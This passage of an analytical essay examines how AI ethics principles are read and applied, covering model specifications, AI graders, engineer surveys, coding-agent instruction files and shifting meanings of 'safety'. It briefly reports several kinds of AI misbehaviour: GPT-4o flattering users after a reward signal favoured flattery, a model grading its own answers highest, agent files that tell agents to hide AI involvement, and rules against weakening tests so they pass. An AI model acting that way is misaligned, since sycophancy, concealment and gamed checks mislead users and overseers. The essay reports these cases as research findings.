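Drafters can tell readers how to interpret the principles in cases that neither the examples nor the ranking cover. OpenAI tells readers to resolve ambiguities by consulting the goals in the preamble, which is close to He and colleagues' broad strategy. In their experiment, that strategy reduced disagreement about assumptions from 0.59 to 0.40, but disagreement about the rule on human control was 0.66, slightly higher than with no strategy. Telling people to consider the purpose of human control will not increase agreement if they disagree about what that purpose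 is.

Public input helps a company decide which reading it should adopt. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the specification. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. The participants didn't read the specification, so the study can't show whether they would have understood it as the drafters did. OpenAI also acknowledges that training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the text, which could have inflated the agreement.

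Asking the public for principles can also add contradictions. He et al. list proposals from an earlier exercise by Anthropic, in which about 1,000 Americans suggested and voted on principles. One proposal was that AI should always be intensely honest, and another was that it should always take people's feelings into account. Someone still has to rank these principles or find an example that shows how to follow both.

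### When every judge agrees and is wrong

Three inspectors who all read "fallen" narrowly would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but all three would pass a robot that ignored a stroke. Models are especially prone to shared mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting method makes verdicts more consistent but doesn't guarantee that the verdicts match what the rule's author meant.

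*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of its own models on 596 requests covering 225 clauses of its specification. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was the only grader, and it gave its own answers the highest score. The researchers took the median of five grades for each answer, but this reduces only random errors. If GPT-5 Thinking misreads a clause, it will probably do so all five times, and it may well have made the same mistake when writing its own answers.

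Guo and Wolfe guard against this by giving the grader a short note on what compliance means for each request. In one example, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. In theory the specification should be enough on its own, but Guo and Wolfe found that grading was more accurate with the notes. They also wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that each note led to the same verdict as the human label. When it didn't, they looked for errors in the note, the grader and the label.

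Comparing judges' verdicts with the drafters' own is the most direct test of whether readers understand a text as its drafters meant it. But the drafters must agree among themselves, and the fourteen people who wrote the British robotics principles produced two versions that don't always match. The method is also slow. OpenAI could consult people who knew the intended reading about the changes it considered after its public survey, but not about the hundreds of thousands of rankings that led to those changes.

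A model may not follow a text even when everybody reads it correctly. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification explicitly discouraged this. The wording was clear, but OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it rewarded the flattery.

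## Comparing the principles with what engineers do

A clearly worded principle may have little effect on a product, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Somebody therefore has to compare the principle with the engineers' work to find out whether it affects the product.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies do this themselves before they release a system. Internal auditors work out how the system could fail to meet each principle the company has declared, then check the system's development for those failures. The proposal uses declared principles because more formal standards were lacking, so auditors have little to check against if a company has declared very little.

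Auditors can interview engineers, survey them, or read the artefacts they write, such as code, tests and settings. Suppose the care company says it respects residents' privacy. In an interview, the engineer who chose the twenty-second wait could explain what she took privacy to mean. A survey could estimate how many of her colleagues think about it. The robot's settings file records whether the bathroom camera is on when the robot arrives, so auditors can check this without relying on anyone's account, but the file doesn't record why.

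### Twenty-one interviews in Australia

In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, an early study, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. Each participant read a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary principles for AI, picked the three or four that mattered most in their work, and described how they had dealt with them.

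The principle called "transparency and explainability" includes telling people when an AI system significantly affects them, but most participants talked only about explaining a model's output. Participants understood fairness as training a model on diverse data, removing details that identify people, or making sure that the people burdened by a system also benefit from it. One participant thought that a loan system had to treat every population the same, but that medical researchers sometimes had to exclude groups at first to find a signal in their data.

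They also disagreed about accountability. One said that the people who create a technology are as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another said that whether a system still works in ten years is "not under our control". The second view has some basis, since another participant had built a system around criteria agreed with a client, who then ignored the system's recommendations and used other criteria.

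These interviews took place at a single research agency before coding agents existed in their present form, so they are now mostly of historical interest. They are still useful for comparison because a much larger 2026 study used the same eight principles.

### What development teams report about themselves

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, including managers, developers, testers and security specialists. Of the 307 who had experience developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, the best-known principle, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law, the least known. About 68% said they considered ethics principles "always" or "often" in their work.

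Managers reported the most familiarity with the principles and security specialists the least, but the differences between roles could be due to chance (p = 0.10). How well people knew governance initiatives such as the EU's AI Act did differ significantly by role (p = 0.0008). Because Baldwin and colleagues ran 16 statistical tests, they lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0031 to limit false positives. Europeans reported less familiarity with most principles than North Americans did, but the differences by location did not meet this threshold (p = 0.01).

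Priorities seemed to vary by region among requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do. Privacy came first in North America (prioritised by 67% of analysts) and Europe (89%), while democracy and the rule of law came first elsewhere (63%). Privacy laws may explain the difference, as Baldwin and colleagues suggest, but the percentages match groups of only about 15, nine and eight people, so the 63% is probably five analysts.

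The survey also asked managers who was responsible for ensuring that the principles were followed. They could choose more than one answer, and 64% chose the development team and 64% chose upper management. Only about half said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics principles.

Self-reports like these are weak evidence of what people do. Someone who claims to be "extremely familiar" with fairness could mean any of the things the CSIRO participants meant by it. When Baldwin and colleagues asked experienced respondents about risks to fairness and justice in their own work, 41% of those who answered said there were none. Counting ethics statements can also mislead. One AI researcher, asked what goes into the ethics statements in their papers, replied "Honestly I lie", and described rewording the same two sentences each time to say that the work poses no risk.

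### One charter, more than fifty business units

Even colleagues may apply the same written policy differently. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units, in sectors such as retail and hospitality. They don't name the company, but five of the nine researchers worked at the luxury group LVMH. The head office had issued a charter with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The charter formally applied to every unit, but each had to work out how to comply, and in 2024 the head office was still developing a way to check compliance.

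The researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents. Some units measured fairness when evaluating models, while others measured only performance. Practices for obtaining customers' consent and comparing results across demographic groups also varied by region. The company had tools for testing fairness and explaining models, but teams often couldn't tell which measures mattered for a particular system, and nobody gave them a clear answer.

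Some of the differences in practice between units may have had causes other than different readings of the charter. A unit that measured only sales performance might have thought fairness meant offering every customer the same products, it might have valued fairness less than sales, or its engineers might never have opened the charter. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe patterns without counting units or quoting conflicting definitions, and they had no access to code or system data. Their study is good evidence that a shared text did not produce shared practice, but it doesn't show whether units disagreed about the charter's meaning or neglected it.

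They recommend setting a few minimum standards for all units, providing tools and advice centrally, and letting each unit decide everything else. They also found that staff were more open when the study was presented as a chance to learn rather than an audit. A company that wants candid answers may therefore need to ensure that the people who ask staff about problems are not the ones who discipline them.

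### What developers tell coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write, test and change software with varying amounts of supervision. Developers direct them partly through files stored with the code. *Context files* apply to a whole project, while *skills*, *commands* and *subagents* cover particular tasks. *Settings* and *hooks* can block an action or run a check automatically. Developers write these files to get work done rather than for researchers, so the files are an unusually good record of what people want from AI at work.

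Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, collected 40,079 such files in English from 8,893 public repositories (shared software projects) on GitHub in August 2026. They split the files at their headings into 229,816 sections. They used two openly available language models to check whether each section concerned any of the eight Australian principles and to extract the relevant words. They counted a file as ethics-related if either model flagged any part of it.

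The result depended heavily on how the researchers explained the task to the models. Given only the definitions of the principles, the models flagged about 13% of files. Three researchers then labelled 1,055 files by hand. This sample, weighted to represent the whole collection, suggested that the models had found only 35% of the relevant files. The researchers discussed borderline cases, added them to the instructions as examples, and ran the models again. This time the models found an estimated 89% of the relevant files, and 85% of the files they flagged were relevant.

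The final count was 15,808 files (39.4%), in 61.5% of repositories. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and correcting for both gives about 38% (39.4% × 0.85 / 0.89). The human labels are a greater source of uncertainty. Two researchers labelled 93 of the files independently and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81), but only one person labelled each of the other 962. The large rise from 13% also means that the 39.4% figure depends as much on where these researchers drew the boundary of ethics as on developers' habits.

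The table compares the files with the CSIRO interviews. The last column lists the most common kind of instruction under each principle, based on a closer reading of 679 files.

| Principle | Interviews that raised it, of 21 | Share of files | Most common instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 13 | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 | 16.0% | Explain actions, decisions and consequences |
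| Privacy and security | 17 | 15.1% | Protect sensitive data |
| Reliability and safety | 19 | 14.4% | Avoid causing damage while working |
| Fairness | 10 | 5.6% | Support different languages and regions |
| Contestability | 8 | 1.2% | Leave decisions open to objection |
| Human-centred values | 3 | 1.2% | Let people remain the authors |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 11 | 0.6% | Limit the burden on the project's community |

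The same four principles lead in both studies, although one was based on scientists' accounts of their projects and the other on instructions to software. Wellbeing fell furthest, perhaps because several CSIRO participants worked on environmental problems, which most software projects don't address.

Engineers mostly interpreted *accountability* as human approval. Of the 95 accountability files that Gao and colleagues read closely, 57 instructed the agent to get approval before steps such as deleting something or publishing code. Only 15 called for a person to review the finished work. Approving an action is much easier than checking its result, as the example of the officer who approved 200 targets in an hour illustrates. The Australian principle also requires the people responsible for a system to be identifiable, but only 18% of these files made a human the owner of the agent's contribution.

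In these files, *transparency* meant honest reporting to a project's developers and maintainers. One file tells the agent to describe its output as "compiled, not tested". Others require it to admit skipped steps or separate what it observed from what it inferred. Fifteen of the 95 transparency files dealt with whether outsiders could tell that AI had helped, and six of those told the agent to hide it. One includes the rule "Nothing carries AI attribution". These six files still count towards the 16.0% because the models identified any statement about a principle, including statements against it.

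In these files, *fairness* meant accessibility and localisation, which is adapting software to different languages and regions. One skill requires the agent to translate every new label into 11 languages and regional variants, and other files call for keyboard navigation or descriptions of images for blind users. None of the 93 fairness files examined concerned discrimination or bias, although the definition of the principle mentions unfair discrimination. Given the sample size, up to about 3% of the roughly 2,200 fairness files in the whole collection, or about 70 files, could still concern discrimination or bias.

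The instructions on privacy were mostly about protecting the project's passwords and access keys, rather than personal information.

Overall, 57% of the samples named developers, maintainers or members of the project's community, while 20% named end users or society. Fairness was the exception, with end users appearing in 63% of its files. Files occasionally considered people outside the project. One for a gliding computer includes what almost any definition would count as a good safety requirement, warning against displays that encourage the pilot to keep staring at the screen.

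### A narrowing or a sensible fit

These instructions fit their setting in many ways. They guide an agent's work on a project, where the people it can most easily mislead or inconvenience are the developers working with it. A program that draws weather maps may offer no opportunity to discriminate. Gao and colleagues also recorded only the people a file mentioned explicitly, and a rule against leaking passwords may protect thousands of users without mentioning them.

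But a developer who follows all the fairness instructions could still build a recruitment tool that works with a screen reader and rejects qualified women. If the company then reported that its agents followed a fairness policy, the word "fairness" would mislead people. Gao and colleagues connect their findings with earlier research on engineers who handle ethical problems within their own technical tasks and leave later harms to others. The CSIRO participant who denied having control over a system's future reasoned similarly.

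I think accountability and transparency fit the setting reasonably well, apart from the lack of review and the instructions to hide AI's role. Fairness is harder to judge because the study didn't sort projects by what their software does. A better test would look only at projects that assess people, such as loan applicants, and search their tests, design documents and agent instructions for any mention of discrimination. Its absence from the instructions would matter little if the tests covered it, but if it appeared nowhere, the engineers would have narrowed the principle or ignored half of it.

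The researchers counted instructions whose content matched a principle, regardless of motive. A developer who requires approval before the agent deletes files may be thinking of accountability, or may be reacting to the loss of a week's work. One settings file blocks a command because it had destroyed work "multiple times". Such rules protect people's files either way, but the motive matters to anyone who wants to credit the published principles with the result.

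The study also didn't test whether agents follow the instructions. Most are ordinary prose, which an agent can overlook or which other text it reads can override. Hooks, settings and similar mechanisms made up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files, though the models may have missed constraints written as code. A setting that blocks an agent's access to a password file, for example, would be more dependable than a written instruction not to read it.

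### Whether principles change anything

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) gave reasons to expect such gaps. He argued that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but that AI development lacks four things that help medicine apply its principles: a common aim backed by a duty to put the patient first, a long history of professional norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. He concluded that agreement on the principles hides deeper disagreement.

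Later evidence best supports his point about aims. Doctors have patients whose interests come first, but a developer may serve an employer, a client, other developers and people she will never meet. The people named in Gao and colleagues' files are mostly those nearest to her.

Mittelstadt's description of norms and methods is now dated. Developers now write specific rules for good conduct, such as a ban on weakening tests to make them pass, and similar rules appear across projects. Some of these rules were written after accidents, much as medical codes changed after scandals. Mittelstadt recommended working up from real cases like these. But even a simple norm on crediting AI is still unsettled, since the instructions on it contradict each other, and teams at the multinational had the tools but still had to work out which ones to use.

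The AI Act and the revised rules on product liability have also increased legal accountability in Europe. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, which neither law requires. He cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The multinational's charter, which nobody yet checked, fits that finding. Privacy may fit it too, since it is backed by some of the strongest laws and the survey's respondents knew and used it more than any other principle. Baldwin and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that privacy is more tangible than the other principles.

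Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further. He calls AI principles meaningless because people contest them, isolated because industry and education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, replies that guidelines are still in their "methodological adolescence" and that some already do better, including one set with more than 70 detailed requirements beneath its principles. He also thinks a vague principle can be useful at the top of a guideline. Since some measures of fairness can't all hold at once, a guideline can name fairness as the general value and require developers to choose a measure, apply it and tell people which one they chose.

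Lundgren considers a requirement workable if a non-expert can tell whether a developer has met it. The instruction to translate each label into 11 languages and variants easily passes this test. One of his own examples, that companies explain a system's limits in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner", is much less certain to pass. He thinks a reasonable standard would settle whether a company had complied, but three AI judges agreed only moderately about OpenAI's specification, which is far more detailed. His advice to make choices and communicate them is more convincing. The multinational's units were already making choices, but the head office often couldn't see them.

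*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* concedes that principles are a weak starting point for writing rules, but defends them as a way to build a professional culture in which people take rules seriously. In the survey, people who were more familiar with the principles also reported using them more, which offers some support for this view. But both answers were self-reported, and people who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to read about it.

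Mittelstadt's claim that principles *alone* guarantee nothing therefore holds, and his critics hardly dispute it. Supporting Munn's claim that they are useless would require comparing similar teams with and without a principle, which none of these studies did. The care company could make this comparison if it had enough engineering teams. Some would get no privacy principle, some the principle alone, and the rest the principle with worked examples and a reviewer who could delay a release. If the first two groups were equally likely to leave the bathroom camera on by default, the principle alone probably made little difference to that decision.

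## Tracking how the meaning of safety has changed

A comparison like that would take months, and it would work only if "privacy" kept the same meaning throughout. Suppose the engineers first use the word for who can see the bathroom pictures, and later for how well the robot encrypts them. The company could then report better privacy even though just as many strangers see the pictures. *Definition drift* occurs when a principle keeps its name but what the name covers changes over time. Researchers have documented it best for "safety", a word that several government bodies have recently removed from their names.

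### Four things to track

Anyone looking for drift needs a baseline, meaning a written definition with a known date and source. They also need dated texts by the same kind of author for the same kind of audience, because a company's research papers and its press releases can use a word differently on the same day. They can then track four things separately:

- *Frequency*: how often the word occurs in a given amount of text.
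- *Neighbours*: which words accompany it.
- *Harms*: which kinds of harm it covers, and how severe they must be.
- *Work*: which tests, staff and budgets carry its name.

The harms that "safety" covers, how often the word is used, and the work done to ensure safety can change independently. If the care company's staff start ticking the "safety" box on the incident form when the robot's voice upsets a resident, the word covers a milder harm without appearing more often. If the company adds loneliness to the definition of safety in its brochure but tests nothing new, the word covers another harm while the company's work stays the same.

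### New harms and milder harms

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened in AI. Their baseline is the definition used in safety science, the engineering tradition behind the car standards, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma.

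The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual broadening of what words about harm mean. *Horizontal* creep adds new kinds of harm, and *vertical* creep adds milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" referred to children's aggression that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The term later spread horizontally to adults at work and to messages online, and vertically to single or unintended acts.

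Fearnley and Habli find two main horizontal additions to AI safety. One is systemic injustice, such as discrimination by hiring software or damage to democratic institutions. The other is existential risk, the possibility that a future AI system escapes human control and causes extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. They count existential risk as new, rather than as an extreme case of the older category of harm to human health, because people who worry about it also fear that humanity could survive but lose its freedom to shape its own future.

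Emotional wellbeing is the vertical addition. Researchers have linked regular chatbot use to distress, dependence and loneliness, and some now want safety tests to cover mental health. Fearnley and Habli suggest that much of this comes from concern for vulnerable users, because a conversation that barely affects most people may harm someone with depression.

They don't judge whether the expansion is good overall. The expansion encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to specify which ones a safety case covers, but it also causes disputes about what the field is for. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

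Which meanings of "safety" look new depends on the baseline. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces "AI safety" as a field to discussions of superintelligence in the mid-2000s. By that baseline, existential risk is the original meaning, and discrimination and emotional distress are the additions. Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from an older field, and most of the AI texts they quote date from 2020 or later. Fearnley and Habli therefore show convincingly that AI researchers use "safety" more broadly than engineers do, but less clearly when the meaning broadened. A stronger test would take AI safety papers from every year since 2005 and record which harms each covers.

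### Counting words at OpenAI

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tracked OpenAI's language over time. They counted words connected with ethics in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "unethical", and 11 of those used such a word only once. By contrast, "safe", "safety" and "safely" together appeared 687 times in the 2024 articles alone.

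A raw count also rises when a company publishes more. If a company used "safety" three times in each of 20 articles one year and three times in each of 200 articles the next, its count would rise from 60 to 600 with no change of emphasis. Wilfley and colleagues do not divide their yearly counts by the amount of text. A partial correction is to compare "safe" with the total for all nine words in their main table, which include "risk", "alignment", "policy" and "ethics":

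| Year | "Safe" and "safety" | All nine words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 192 | 63% |
| 2022 | 64 | 195 | 33% |
| 2023 | 384 | 850 | 45% |
| 2024 | 687 | 1,357 | 51% |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 675 | 48% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the count for "safe" rose almost elevenfold while the combined count for the nine words rose sevenfold, so the share for "safe" grew, but it remained below its 2019 level. The 2019 figure may be inflated because OpenAI released a testing platform called Safety Gym that year, and the count includes its name.

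The yearly counts for "ethics" also need care because they add up to 16, the same as the number of articles, although five articles used such words more than once. They may count articles, or fewer forms of the word, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 687. The gap is so large that this hardly matters for the main finding.

The words next to "safety" are more informative. Early articles contained phrases such as "concrete safety problem", which refers to research. By 2023 and 2024 the common phrases included "safety risk" and "safety security committee", the latter referring to a company body. By mid-2025 they included "safety check" and "safety testing", which refer to procedures.

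Word frequency alone can mislead because meanings change. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, but the similar counts don't reflect a steady interest in regulation. In 2017, the word mostly meant the rule by which a program chooses its next action. Later uses were mostly about governance, as in "usage policy".

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has narrowed its public language from ethics to safety and risk, and they call this ethics-washing. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Ethics-washing usually means substituting ethical language for ethical conduct, and OpenAI hardly used the word "ethics". An article about protecting children can also address an ethical problem without using the word. To show that the language covers for poor conduct, researchers would have to examine the conduct, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future work.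 OpenAI's language also varied by audience. Of the OpenAI research publications they reviewed, 17% mentioned ethics, more than four times the rate for web articles.

### What companies discuss under the heading of safety

For *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou closely read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than counting words. The harms in these documents range from bias and misinformation to biological weapons and systems that deceive their developers. That range is about as wide as the concept Fearnley and Habli describe.

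The companies also present safety as a continuing process of testing, gradual release and correction. OpenAI says there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Car engineers would agree, but they define safety as a property of the vehicle. Under the companies' usage, a developer could follow every step of its process and release a dangerous model, and its work would still be called "safety".

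De and colleagues found that the documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments but did not make clear who would face consequences after an accident. Google, for example, advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI.

The method limits what the study can show about the word "safety". The researchers searched for seven terms, including "accountability", "transparency" and "trust", because they already held a broad view of safety. A document could enter the collection without mentioning safety, so the breadth of the topics partly reflects the search. They also collected everything by July 2025 and did not compare earlier years with later ones. Their collection would be a good baseline for repeating the search in 2030.

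### Safety, security and *anquan*

Some changes concern the boundary between safety and security. Lin and colleagues draw it by intent: safety is about unintended harm, and security is about deliberate attacks. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, also uses a distinction by direction, taken from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. On that view, safety is about what a system does to its surroundings, and security is about what the surroundings do to the system. The two tests usually agree, but not always:

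| Case | By direction | By intent |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor lets the care robot's arm break a wrist | Safety | Safety |
| An intruder copies the bathroom pictures | Security | Security |
| An intruder takes over the arm and breaks a wrist | A security failure that causes a safety failure | A security failure that causes a safety failure |
| A criminal asks a chatbot how to make a poison, and it explains | Safety | Security |

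The last case matters most for governments, and official usage differs on it. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks.

In Chinese, one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, explains that technical compounds can be more specific, such as *gongneng anquan* for functional safety, but that ordinary technical writing has no separate words for the two general terms. "AI safety" and "AI security" are therefore translated the same way. The German word *Sicherheit* is similarly ambiguous.

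Zhao describes an automated car whose developers claim in its safety case to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could bypass the check on software updates and change how the car perceives obstacles. If reviewers call this an *anquan* problem, they may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not for evidence about the update system. Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保), a word for protective security, whenever writers mean security, but keeping the official names of laws and standards. The main objection is that *anquan* is already fixed in laws, standards and textbooks, so Zhao suggests starting with new papers and adding the English term in brackets.

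The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so counting its uses in policy documents would not reveal even a complete shift from preventing accidents to stopping attackers. A researcher would have to read each passage and record what harm it describes and whether that harm is intentional.

### Three bodies that dropped the word

In English, such a shift can be visible on the door. Three government bodies have replaced "safety" in their names since the start of 2025:

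| Body | Earlier remit | Remit after the change |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, renamed AI Security Institute in February 2025 | Risks from advanced models, including discrimination, manipulation and effects on democracy | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| US AI Safety Institute, renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 | Research, guidelines and voluntary testing for AI safety | Voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessment of foreign AI, and opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
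| AI Safety Institute Consortium, renamed NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 | Guidelines and standards for measuring AI, with a focus on safety | Measurement, innovation, adoption and promotion of American AI |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first change. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he says that the institute's work "won't change", but the release also rules out a focus on bias. Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little work on bias despite its published remit. Kyle took that position in a statement to Parliament, saying that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the institute's operative concept of safety had been narrower than its manifest one,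 and the new name matched the operative one.

A joint test of an Anthropic model, published by the British and American institutes in November 2024, gives this some support. It covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards, which would all fit under the new name. But one test is weak evidence about a whole institute, and the remit on paper did become narrower. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include almost any risk from AI.

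The American institute's change was sharper in tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Observers disagreed about how much would change. Writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presents the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". Carvao (2025) sees a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The institute's list of tasks partly supports both views. Voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangerous capabilities continue earlier work, while resisting foreign regulation has little to do with preventing harm.

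The centre has since changed its name again. In July 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) still called it CAISI. By October, after a White House executive order on "super intelligence", Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer compare its work with what came before.

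The consortium brings together more than 280 organisations under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST announced that the group would continue "some" of its previous work. Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said it would continue "much" of that work. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the agency never published records of the group's meetings or achievements, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out. Members may now describe the consortium publicly only in wording that NIST has approved.

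The consortium's six task groups look more like safety work than its new name suggests. They cover testing, risk assessment, evaluation methods, documentation, the flaws of language models, and chemical and biological security, which already had a group before the renaming. One group has "bias" in its title, but its description doesn't mention discrimination. It lists misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Searching for the word "bias" is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether the consortium kept discrimination as a topic.

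### Learning, interest or politics

People may have changed the meaning of safety because they learned about new risks. If so, evidence of harm should appear before the new usage, groups with opposing interests should adopt it, and the term should still cover the old harms. The extension of safety to emotional wellbeing fits this explanation fairly well. Chatbots that imitate friends created a problem that older machines did not, and researchers studied it before proposing mental-health tests. Learning about cyberattacks and weapons could also explain why governments gave them more attention. But learning about new risks doesn't explain why Britain's institute ruled out a focus on bias, since Kyle offered no evidence that biased systems had become less harmful.

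If institutional interest drove the change, the new meaning would benefit whoever introduced it and would tend to appear around product launches, funding decisions or new laws. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and loosened their meaning, which makes it easier to sell AI for military use. They contrast AI, which has no agreed limit on acceptable risk, with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

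Their argument is a reason to also track how much risk counts as acceptable. "Safety" could come to cover more harms while requiring less protection against each, and a list of harms alone would make this look like progress. But vague limits are weak evidence of self-interested motives, because a young technology might have them even if everyone involved were impartial. The evidence would be much stronger if a company relaxed a limit shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded it. Researchers have interests too. Someone who studies discrimination has a better chance of getting safety funding if discrimination counts as a safety problem.

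Political choice best explains the American renamings. On this explanation, we would expect changes to follow elections and officials to justify them by priorities, without needing new evidence about harm. Lutnick acted under Trump's direction, within five months of Trump's return to office. NIST links the consortium's new direction to an executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan. The National (2026) connects the new direction with the 2024 Republican platform, which promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

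The evidence from Britain is mixed. Kyle's statement to the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" was a political message, and the new team on criminal misuse was a real change in the work. The earlier joint test nevertheless suggests that part of his explanation was accurate. More than one explanation can also be true, since a minister may choose among risks that researchers have discovered and prefer those that companies don't mind him regulating.

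### Telling a revision from drift

Revising a definition is a decision, and a good record of it includes the old text, the new text, the date, the person responsible and the reason. OpenAI's release notes record revisions to its model specification, and researchers listed which indicators they had changed in the Transparency Index. Meanings also drift through usage, without anyone deciding to change them. "Safety" spread to emotional wellbeing in this way, and no such record of that change exists.

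Some revisions are unannounced. OpenAI first tagged its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" with "Safety & Alignment", but the tag is now just "Safety". Wilfley and colleagues found this change by checking old copies of the page in the Internet Archive. Anyone using today's tags to study OpenAI's priorities in 2023 would unknowingly be relying on a later classification.

People can test the reasons Kyle and Lutnick gave for the name changes. If Kyle's explanation is right, the British institute's evaluations should have covered much the same subjects before and after February 2025, apart from the new work on crime. If Lutnick's is right, American developers should now face fewer or looser demands. If the work doesn't match the stated reason, the announcement is evidence of when the name changed but doesn't explain why.

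The care company can avoid most of these problems by numbering its definitions and applying the old one alongside the new one for at least a year. Suppose version 1 of its safety definition covers injuries and missed falls, and the company records 40 incidents in 2026. In 2027 it adopts version 2, which adds emotional distress caused by the robot, and records 30 injuries or missed falls and 35 cases of distress, for a total of 65. Incidents fell by a quarter under the old definition, but families who saw only the two totals would think the robots had become more dangerous.
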